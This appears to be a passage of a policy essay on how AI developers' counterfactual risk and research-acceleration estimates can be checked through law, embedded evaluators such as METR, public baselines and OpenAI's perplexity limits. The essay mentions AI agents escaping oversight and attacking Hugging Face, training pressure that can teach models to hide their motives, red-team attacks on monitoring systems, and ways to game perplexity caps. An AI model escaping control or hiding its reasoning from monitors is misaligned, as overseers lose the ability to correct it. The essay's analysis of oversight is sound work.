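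Supporters can reply that publishing the reasoning creates pressure in the other direction. In May 2025, Anthropic published a report explaining why its new safeguards met its standard. Karnofsky recalls that when staff later discussed loosening a safeguard, people often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. He also expects outsiders to compare companies' reports and push the weaker ones to improve. His recollection is useful evidence that publication affects decisions, but those decisions were about safeguards, and staff can't inspect a counterfactual the way they can inspect a safeguard.

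### What California would have to prove

SB 53 gives this view some legal backing. It prohibits frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk (reproduced in Counsel Stack, *California § 22757.12*, 2025). It also prohibits large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. Both prohibitions exempt any statement that was "in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances".

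To win a case about an estimate, California's attorney general would have to show that the developer made a statement on one of these subjects, that it was false or misleading, and that the error or omission was material. The statement must also fall outside the exemption, which it does if it was either dishonest or unreasonable. The section does not specify which side must prove that.

It is difficult to prove that an estimate is false, because nobody can observe the true counterfactual. The attorney general would probably do better to argue that the developer misled readers about its evidence, its method or its actual beliefs. The act helps with that argument by requiring a developer that redacts a required document to keep the unredacted information for five years.

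A statement made in good faith, meaning the developer believed it, can still be unreasonable if the developer's evidence didn't support it. Suppose a company's staff produce estimates of 1.4, 1.8 and 2.3 for how many times faster AI has made its research. The threshold is 2, and the company publishes 1.4.

| What happened inside the company | Good faith | Reasonable | Exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives believed 2.3 but published 1.4 | No | Possibly | No |
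| Executives believed 1.4 because of a small survey and ignored the usage logs | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
| Executives weighed all the evidence and explained why they rejected 2.3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Executives sincerely preferred 1.4 and did not mention the other estimates | Probably | Open to dispute | Open to dispute |

The company in the third row is protected even if the true figure was 2.5. This is sensible because punishing honest errors about a quantity no one can observe would discourage developers from publishing estimates. American tax law similarly protects companies from some penalties if they have properly documented their transfer prices. The fourth row is more troubling because people who want a low number can come to believe it, and a court may struggle to call 1.4 unreasonable if competent staff produced it.

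The penalties are modest. Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026) sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue. For a developer just large enough to face these penalties, the maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue. An analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025), shows that legislators narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns by cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million, adding the good-faith exemption and dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

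The rule may also miss the estimates that matter most. The act does not list faster AI research as a harm, so the attorney general would have to connect a misleading figure for acceleration to a listed harm or to the company's compliance with the framework it adopted under the act. The words "catastrophic risk" in a risk report may not be enough to bring an estimate under the rule, because Anthropic's own policy does not use the act's definition of the term.

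California has challenged a developer's safety assurances in court. In November 2026, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accused OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards before its agents attacked Hugging Face. The complaint, which cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws, alleges that OpenAI promised strict control and constant oversight of its experiments but missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. A case about a counterfactual would be harder to prove than these allegations, which concern events that left records.

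### What investors could do

Investors can sue without waiting for the attorney general, and their losses can far exceed $1 million. A company that registers shares for public sale, as Anthropic moved to do in 2026, can be liable for material misstatements in its filing, even innocent ones. Opinions get more protection, because the US Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that a sincere opinion is not untrue merely because it proves wrong. But a company can still be liable if it omits facts about how it formed the opinion and the omission misleads a reasonable investor. An estimate of AI research acceleration would probably count as an opinion, so the company's account of its evidence would matter more than the number.

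Securities law also discourages a company from giving conflicting accounts to different audiences. A developer might want to tell investors that AI is transforming its research and tell regulators that the effect is well below a threshold. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) warns that plaintiffs can compare such statements. It describes a lawsuit against General Motors and its driverless-car company, Cruise, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet. Cruise had publicly suggested that the car stopped on impact. The court compared this with regulators' records, and in March 2025 it let key claims go ahead.

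The same court rejected claims over the phrase "fully driverless", because reasonable investors would have taken it to mean only that the car had no safety driver. It allowed claims over "Level 4", because the term's technical definition gave the court a benchmark for judging the company's statements. By that reasoning, a developer that reports against a precise definition of "double the rate of progress" is easier to hold to account than one that calls its progress "fast". Unfortunately, this also gives developers a reason to be vague. Pao and colleagues advise companies that plain, nontechnical language is safer in public statements, but readers need precise, technical definitions to check a counterfactual estimate.

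### Staff as a check

Employees can compare a published estimate with what they see at work. Anthropic promises to share unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, and minimally redacted ones with all regular-clearance staff. Until July 2026, all regular-clearance staff were supposed to get the unredacted version. Anthropic attributed the change to its growth and the sensitivity of some information.

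Staff can report suspected violations of the policy anonymously and choose among recipients. If a report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The company promises to protect staff who report from retaliation and to give the board quarterly updates. An outside firm reviews compliance with the main procedures about once a year, but it does not judge whether the estimates are right.

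Under SB 53, employees can now go to the authorities if they believe a large developer has made materially false or misleading statements about its framework, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. The act's specific protections for reporting catastrophic risk cover only staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, and legislators removed contractors from those protections. An article in Tech Policy Press objected that whistleblowers reporting catastrophic risk need more than a good-faith belief, and that the act's definition of catastrophic risk sets too high a bar.

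Publishing a figure that the company's own evidence plainly contradicts is risky when two hundred informed people will read it. Those readers are less likely to expose an estimate at the convenient end of a defensible range. An engineer who privately thinks the answer is 2.3 disagrees with management but has no proof of wrongdoing, and may also own shares in the company.

### Motivated reasoning and movable thresholds

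Karnofsky accepts that flexible policies leave more room for motivated reasoning, but replies that rigid ones can commit a company to the wrong action, encourage staff to satisfy the wording rather than the purpose, and turn people against safety work. He would rather get the most risk reduction per unit of "business pain". That is a reasonable way to choose safeguards, but it doesn't answer the worry about measurement, because a company can be flexible about how it responds to a risk without being flexible about how it estimates it.

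Mowshowitz asks who decides whether a developer has made a strong argument. Presumably Anthropic decides for itself, and he doubts that readers who accept this would let OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI do the same. He acknowledges the best reply, which is that a government with a veto over releases could use it as leverage for other purposes. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticizes California's law for having no way to verify that companies keep their commitments and for not requiring them to reduce the catastrophic risks they find.

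Critics also object that the developer can revise the threshold. Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum LessWrong, replied to Karnofsky's post that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the old policy was binding. He considered the rewrite a meaningful breach of a promise, even though the text had always allowed revisions. Karnofsky disputes the general complaint that the company can revise the policy at any time, since he began pushing for version 3 in February 2025 and needed a year of effort. But Anthropic then revised the research threshold twice in five months. The board must approve changes, and Anthropic publishes them, so outsiders can criticise a revision but cannot stop it.

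### What would have to be true

This view depends on developers' honest errors falling in both directions. If the errors usually favor the developer, checking each estimate for good faith will not reveal the bias, because every estimate may be sincere.

This view also requires the range of reasonable estimates to be narrow compared with the distance to the threshold. It hardly matters who chooses the number if competent people with the same evidence would all answer between 1.4 and 1.6. But if their answers could fall anywhere from 1.4 to 2.3, the company is effectively choosing its own obligations when it chooses an estimate.

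To deter a company from deliberately giving a low estimate, someone who has seen the evidence must be willing to contradict the company, and the consequences of being caught must outweigh the benefit of the low estimate. A $1 million penalty is unlikely to be enough when the alternative is delaying a frontier model, so much of the deterrence would have to come from investors, staff and the company's reputation.

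Finally, the threshold has to stay fixed while the developer estimates against it. A developer could guarantee this by applying any looser threshold only to models it has not yet begun to train.

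## The view that outsiders with inside access should test the estimate

Employees who disagree with a published estimate have to contradict their employer, so some people would have outsiders test it instead. The developer would still make the estimate, but someone independent would see the data behind it and publish an opinion on it.

### Why outsiders need to go inside

Anthropic now supports this arrangement. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company says it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything, because some of the information would help attackers or competitors. It would rather let outsiders read that information and tell the public what they concluded and why.

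Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues for this view in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model can also be dangerous while only the company's staff are using it, and the danger may depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model.

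Apollo was writing about loss of control, but its argument is even stronger for AI research acceleration, because a finished model doesn't show how fast its developer worked, let alone how fast the developer would have worked without AI.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a further reason in his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing "employee-like access", so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. The blogger SE Gyges reproduces the passage in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026). Amodei called this access the key step for verifying any promise to slow down, and committed Anthropic to providing it without waiting for its competitors.

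### How the terms changed

METR did its early work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude under nondisclosure agreements and had no right to share its findings outside the companies. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR said it had not "audited" either model.

Anthropic gave METR much more access in 2025. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting on their own. METR read the unredacted report and an internal critique of it, and asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. Anthropic could check METR's text before publication but made no changes.

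The follow-up questions exposed a mistake. Anthropic had first indicated that training put negligible pressure on the models' written reasoning. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to hide its motives. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A reviewer who saw only the finished report would probably have missed the mistake.

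Other checks were weaker. METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to check whether their accounts matched, but had done only one interview when it wrote the review. It also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of the combined gain from computing power and better algorithms in newer models. Anthropic redacted those estimates from the public report, one of the few redactions that mattered to METR's conclusions, so readers had to rely on METR's account of figures that METR itself had taken on trust. METR acknowledged at the time that it had assumed good faith on many points and that its practices would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

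Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI next took part in a joint exercise for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, letting METR test internal models and see non-public evidence. Each company decided which parts of its non-public evidence METR could disclose, but METR kept editorial control.

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Five days later, METR published a review under the older terms, which let Anthropic veto the whole text or redact any part of it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, reported that Anthropic redacted nothing and that their conclusions did not change while the company checked the text. But they had worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and they called their review "relatively lightweight".

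The new terms are better in most respects. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, but these categories do little to restrain the company because it also decides what falls into them.

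In its November 5 review, METR described Anthropic's broader right to redact any non-public information. In exchange, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used that right and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. Readers can then tell when important evidence is missing, although they can't judge it for themselves.

On November 27, Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee of Britain's House of Commons, asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's report on research acceleration. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4, citing commercial sensitivity, but accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR’s work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day that commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish something, but not a reason to withhold it from a committee that would keep it confidential, and asked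 for a copy by December 11. Byrne's argument is stronger unless Anthropic thinks the committee would leak the report.

### Who chooses the reviewer and who pays

Anthropic chose METR and also works with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. It is in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

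METR accepts no money from AI companies. Most of its funding comes from foundations and individual donors, and a small part from a contract to advise the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, on assessing loss-of-control risks. It also refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. This policy partly answers Karnofsky's worry that Anthropic's staff could become major donors to their own reviewers.

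But METR accepts "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models, for evaluations, research and engineering. Some free use is unavoidable because testing a model requires running it. Free tokens for general research are harder to reconcile with Anthropic's rule about operational dependence.

A developer that chooses its reviewers can influence them even without paying them, because a reviewer that wants to be invited back has a reason to be agreeable. Experiments on auditors' pay in other industries suggest that such incentives affect what auditors report.

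### The dispute over METR's independence

Gyges published the most forceful criticism in September 2026, a month before Anthropic announced the new terms. The main objection is about social ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some AI lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

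Gyges also traces METR's funding. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of nonprofit work on AI, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. Karnofsky used to run it, and now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Coefficient Giving funded a program at the RAND Corporation, which in turn gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to end up at METR, but admits to having no proof. According to METR's *Updates*, METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it does not appear to depend on this one grant.

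METR is also much smaller than Anthropic, which employs thousands of people. METR has told the press that it has about 35 employees, and Gyges thinks only a small fraction of them work directly on evaluating models. Haggstrom, in *The situation we are in*, quotes a statement that METR and other independent organizations feel "woefully under-resourced" for the pace of AI development and the number of assessments that companies and governments request. Six people with good access might be enough to examine one estimate of research acceleration, but they could not also check every uplift trial and every claim about safeguards.

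METR generally tries to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and discloses the rest in its reports. Readers can then discount a biased opinion, but they don't know by how much. This matters more for counterfactuals than for most of what METR examines. In spring 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Friendship with the company's staff could hardly have changed whether those vulnerabilities existed. But a reviewer checking an estimate of how fast research would have gone without AI could give a friend the benefit of the doubt at every step without making an identifiable error.

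METR's public disagreement with Anthropic over the early-warning threshold is some evidence of its independence, because a captured reviewer could easily have avoided it. But METR had less to lose from that disagreement than it would have had from disputing the company's low estimate of catastrophic risk.

### Bank examiners and the European Commission

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some large banks. Gyges called the comparison a "malicious lie". That accusation goes too far, since Amodei described the bank supervisors as "regulatory" and the evaluators as third parties. But the evaluators do have less power. Anthropic invited METR's staff into its offices and, as Gyges points out, can also make them leave, which a bank cannot do to its supervisors.

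Payment is not the main difference between bank supervisors and private auditors. Some supervisors, including the agency that oversees national banks in the United States, get most of their budget from fees on the banks they supervise. These fees cause less trouble than they would for a private auditor, because the banks cannot refuse to pay or choose a friendlier agency.

Bank examiners also keep most of their findings confidential, but they can still influence banks because their agencies can order a bank to change its behaviour. METR cannot order Anthropic to do anything. Its influence depends on what it publishes, so each redaction reduces that influence more than secrecy reduces a bank examiner's.

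The European Commission has powers closer to a bank supervisor's. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed it to evaluate general-purpose models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to a model, including its source code. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| | METR at Anthropic | US bank examiner | European Commission |
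|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the reviewer | Anthropic | A government agency | The Commission |
| Who pays | Donors; Anthropic supplies workspace and equipment | The agency, often from compulsory fees | The EU |
| Can the company refuse? | Yes | No | Only by risking a fine |
| Main source of influence | Publishing its findings | Orders and penalties | Fines and limits on market access |

These powers are better suited to testing estimates of uplift than of research acceleration. The Commission could run its own trial of how much a model helps novices, because that requires the model and some volunteers. But acceleration depends on how a company works, and source code does not show how much its engineers would have got done without AI. The act also exempts research and development on a model before it goes on the market, which is when much of the acceleration happens.

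EconoTimes reports that Anthropic aims to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. A legal right of access would address Gyges's point about eviction, but it would not make METR larger.

### What other developers have pledged

Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which they pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November, which commits them to outside testing only "where appropriate". Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call.

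OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went further in September by promising to match Anthropic's employee-level access. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the agreements fell short of Altman's promise. Each assessor gets the access OpenAI thinks its task needs. METR, for example, will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI says the first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards, so they may not produce an outside opinion on how much AI speeds up the company's research.

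Apollo's terms are unusually detailed. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest to the information, Apollo can say so.

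This last rule would seriously hinder a review of research acceleration, because engineers' accounts of how they would work without AI are some of the best evidence available, and an outsider often cannot verify them independently.

### Checking an argument or making an estimate

A reviewer can check whether a developer's evidence supports its conclusion, or gather evidence and reach a separate conclusion. METR took the first approach in its 2025 pilot, grading Anthropic's claims on the adequacy of the information and the rigor of the analysis, and saying whether it agreed. In November 2026 it did both, publishing its own estimate of research acceleration alongside its review of Anthropic's report.

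In the earlier invented example, a company's staff produced estimates of 1.4, 1.8 and 2.3, and the company published 1.4. A reviewer who reads only the risk report may find the argument for 1.4 sound. A reviewer with access to internal documents can find the other two estimates and ask why the company rejected them. A reviewer who makes a new estimate from the usage logs may get 1.9, which none of the staff proposed.

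In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues for more of this independent investigation. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity. In her view, companies' claims about loss-of-control risk are too vague to verify or disprove, so outsiders should produce new evidence. They should also publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can form their own views and notice if an evaluator is incompetent or too friendly. She thinks METR came close to this in its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, although it did not share its prompts or code.

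Anthropic's redactions make Cotra's standard hard to meet for research acceleration. Independent reviewers can also only estimate, so a reviewer who arrives at 1.9 cannot prove that the company's 1.4 is wrong. But the reviewer has less to gain from a low number.

Even then, the reviewer's estimate has no direct effect on the company's obligations, because Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed its research threshold. The reviewer also has to use the developer's baseline. If that baseline is too lenient, even a fully independent reviewer with complete access will measure accurately against the wrong baseline.

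## The view that someone else should set the baseline

An outside reviewer who has to accept the developer's baseline can do little if that baseline is lenient. On a stricter view, a company with a stake in the answer should not choose the comparison. A public body could set the baseline and its date. Alternatively, thresholds could refer to absolute risk, which requires no counterfactual estimate, or to something that people can measure directly, as OpenAI proposed in November 2026.

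### How five developers can each add nothing

Ziosi and colleagues warn of a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which shifting baselines let absolute risk rise across the industry without anyone detecting it. This can happen over time, as each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, or when several developers make their estimates on the same day.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team of attackers succeeds 2% of the time without AI and 10% of the time with any one of five equally capable models. A second model doesn't help them further. Each developer estimates its marginal risk by subtracting the risk that would remain if its own model disappeared:

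$$m_i = R(\text{all models}) - R(\text{all models except } i)$$

If any one of the five models were withdrawn, the attackers would switch to one of the other four and still succeed 10% of the time. Every developer can therefore truthfully report a marginal risk of zero, even though the five models together have raised the attackers' success rate by eight percentage points.

Loss of control works differently because a rival's unsafe model doesn't make a developer's own model safer. If five developers each have an independent 1% chance of losing control of a model in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 4.9%, and removing one developer lowers it by almost a full percentage point. So subtracting what others already permit hides much more risk when attackers can substitute one model for another than when the danger is an accident inside the company.

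### Letting a public body fix the baseline

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that regulators are ultimately the most appropriate ones to decide how much risk is acceptable. A regulator could also tell every developer what to compare its models with, such as the tools available at the end of 2021. All five developers in the example would then report that their models multiply the attackers' success rate by five. None could lower that figure by releasing a weaker model first or citing a rival's model.

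However, the regulator would have fixed only the description of the baseline, and someone would still have to estimate how well people would perform under those conditions. A developer that wanted a low uplift could recruit unusually skilled people for the group without the model. To prevent this, the regulator could run that group itself and publish one success rate for all developers to use. Recruiting the group would get harder each year, as more people learned some of their skills from AI.

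A fixed baseline also makes reports less accurate about what a safeguard would achieve today. If a sixth developer released an equally capable model, it would have to report fivefold uplift too, although blocking misuse of that model alone would stop almost no attacks. Developers would have a reason to lobby over the baseline date. Governments have had mixed results with fixed rules in tax, carbon markets and banking, but under a fixed rule the argument over the date at least happens in public and is settled before anyone knows a particular model's score.

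### Using absolute risk instead

Koessler and colleagues distinguish capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which directly define how much harm is too much at a given likelihood. They consider risk thresholds more principled but harder to evaluate reliably. For now, they recommend that companies decide how much risk is tolerable, use that to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those capability thresholds when making decisions.

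A risk threshold can still depend on a counterfactual. One of the paper's examples limits how much an AI system may increase the likelihood of a given harm, and an increase can only be measured against a baseline. To avoid needing a baseline, the threshold has to limit the total risk. According to Ziosi and colleagues, most mature safety-critical industries already work this way, checking the risk before and after safeguards against criteria they set in advance.

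If the limit were 5%, all five developers in the example would exceed it, because a team using any of their models succeeds 10% of the time. Adding the five figures together would count the same attackers five times. Absolute risk therefore overstates how much harm one developer could prevent by acting alone, while marginal risk can leave out the harm that all five could prevent together.

The greater loss of accuracy comes from forecasting the catastrophe itself. A trial can compare two groups on a stand-in task, but the absolute risk also depends on how many people will attempt an attack, how often they will get past the safeguards, and how much damage they will do. If competent estimates of the annual risk range from one in a thousand to one in a hundred thousand, a developer can defensibly claim to be above or below a limit of one in ten thousand. Absolute thresholds stop the developer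 from manipulating the baseline, but they may leave it more room to choose a convenient estimate.

### When one developer stops alone

Until February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to reducing its models' absolute risk to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. The company gave this up because of what the 2026 version calls a collective action problem.

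In the example, if the most careful of the five developers withdraws its model, the attackers still succeed 10% of the time. A rule that requires a careful company to stop, without restraining anyone else, could even make a catastrophe more likely. Anthropic argues that the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research.

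A simple model shows why competitors might keep going even if they fear disaster. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats AI development as a race in which the leader gains a large advantage and a catastrophe would hurt everyone. In simplified form, let $W$ be the value of coming first, $L$ the value of coming second, $p$ the chance of catastrophe and $D$ its cost to the developer:

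$$\text{race: } W - pD \qquad\qquad \text{wait: } L - pD$$

The expected loss from catastrophe appears on both sides and cancels out, so a developer prefers to race whenever $W$ is greater than $L$, however large $D$ is. But this assumes that waiting doesn't change $p$. If waiting lowers the chance of catastrophe to $q$, it avoids an expected loss of $(p-q)D$, which can be very large even when $p-q$ is small. The case for continuing then depends on an estimate of the marginal risk, $p-q$, and a developer that wants to continue has a motive to believe it is zero.

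Every developer can make this argument about the others, which helps explain why OpenAI drew criticism for reserving the right to adjust its requirements after a rival's release, as Fortune (2025) reported. Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". Both companies have since briefly slowed down on their own. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026. In November, Amodei said that Anthropic was delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). These pauses show that a leading company can tolerate a delay of some weeks, but a careful developer might need to stop for years.

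### How Anthropic tries to do both

A developer that believes stopping alone would be useless can still publish the whole risk. Anthropic promises to acknowledge significant absolute risk. It also requires its risk reports to analyse the absolute risk that remains from each threat after safeguards, and to explain whether the benefits justify the risks. The company can cite its small marginal share of the risk as a reason to continue, but only with extra disclosure and approval.

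Under this policy, an honest developer among the five would report the attackers' 10% success rate, acknowledge that withdrawing its own model would not change that rate, and explain why it was keeping the model available anyway. If all five did this, governments could see a shared problem that would stay hidden if each developer reported only that its marginal effect was zero.

This is a sensible compromise for disclosure, but it restrains Anthropic much less than its old standard did. The policy sets no level of absolute risk at which Anthropic must stop regardless of what its competitors do. Anthropic has to disclose more about marginal risk only if the risk across the industry is "high", and it makes that judgment itself. A low estimate of absolute risk would therefore remove the extra disclosure requirement, much as a low estimate of acceleration can remove the requirement for external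 review.

### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

On November 30, 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Under the proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, all frontier developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each successive threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. If "human abilities" includes what people can do with AI, this resembles a moving baseline, because each new model could help justify a looser limit on the next.

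OpenAI suggested perplexity as a common measure of progress. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text, which it processes in tokens, meaning words or pieces of words. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, then over $N$ tokens:

$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

A lower score means better predictions. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, while OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8. If the scores use natural logarithms, as is standard, the typical (geometric mean) probability that the models gave the correct token rose from about 37% to at least 45%.

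Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), had argued for the measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He expects more transformative abilities at scores of around 0.68 to 0.70. He proposed that developers commit to limits based on perplexity and other measurements until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models, such as a successor to today's methods of monitoring their written reasoning.

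The score needs no counterfactual, because it measures only how well the model predicts the test text. It captures progress from any source that improves prediction, whereas a limit on computing power would miss better algorithms. It can also reveal sudden changes. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), calculated that log-perplexity at OpenAI fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the faster rate, log-perplexity would fall from 0.80 to 0.70 in about eight months.

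### What perplexity misses

Perplexity measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning to teach it to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all the progress between the two models.

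Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made the same objection in his reply to OpenAI. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng) reported his figures in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). GPT-4.5 had a lower (better) loss, also called log-perplexity, than o3, but it scored 137 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability, while o3 scored 149. A limit based on loss would have stopped the less capable model first.

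In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress such a limit would miss. He used the perplexity and release date of 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, to predict their scores on a general index of ability. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. The first rate is 52% of the second (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%), so a cap might at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether this would hold for closed models, and developers facing a real cap would probably put more effort into the methods it didn't restrict.

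In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) accepts that loss is an excellent research tool but worries that a limit on it would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries more risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

The score is also a weak indicator of harm. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which scores, and Pachocki says he doesn't know what will appear at 0.70. Of the three approaches, a perplexity limit gives up the most accuracy, because it relies on a precise measurement of perplexity instead of an uncertain estimate of danger.

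### How a developer could game it

Developers normally want to do well on tests, but under this proposal they would benefit from doing badly. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that assigns zero probability to any token containing the letter Z. This makes its perplexity infinite on ordinary text, but the model can still be extremely capable.

A subtler method is to make the model overconfident. Suppose one model's top guess is right for eight tokens out of ten. It gives the correct token a probability of 70% in those eight cases and 20% in the other two, so its log-perplexity is about 0.61. Another model guesses nine out of ten correctly, with 99% confidence each time, but gives the correct token a probability of only 0.1% in the remaining case. Its log-perplexity is about 0.70, a worse score, although it is right more often. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026)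 shows mathematically that the more accurate model does not always have the better perplexity. A developer could exaggerate a model's confidence before the test and reverse the change afterwards.

Comparisons between companies also depend on how each one divides text into tokens. Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,040. If one divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,600, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.65. Measuring loss per word removes the difference, and OpenAI staff replied that such adjustments were not hard. Developers would also need to agree on a shared test text, since OpenAI's published scores come from tests on its own code. Without these adjustments,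 a company with a stake in the result would again choose the basis for comparison.

Manheim thinks perplexity is harder to game than most plausible alternatives, but agrees that sabotage would be easy. An outside tester with access to the model could look for signs of sabotage, so a measurable limit still requires the kind of access METR has at Anthropic. OpenAI has not proposed a first limit. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's post also did not specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) dismissed the post as a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

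On the same day as OpenAI's post, Amodei announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. A reviewer with access to the company's logs could check compliance with this simpler rule without estimating a counterfactual or measuring ability, but the rule requires the same wait for a slightly better model as for a far more dangerous one.

Kaplan would supplement perplexity with measures of a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These would cover much of what perplexity misses. But someone would again have to estimate how fast research would have gone without AI to measure the speed-up.

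## Do firms' estimates lean in their favour? The record of transfer pricing

For about ninety years, multinational groups have had to estimate what unrelated firms would have charged each other for the deals made within the group. These estimates, called arm's-length prices, affect how much tax a group pays, so transfer pricing is a long record of how firms make estimates when they can profit from the result.

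Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group makes coffee machines in a country that taxes profit at 10% and sells them through a subsidiary in a country that taxes profit at 30%. Each machine costs $60 to make and $20 to sell, and customers pay $120. The group earns $40 per machine whatever it charges itself. If the subsidiary pays $70 for the machine, $10 of the profit arises in the low-tax country and $30 in the high-tax one, and the total tax is $10. If the subsidiary pays $95, the tax falls to $5. For an internal price of $p$ dollars:

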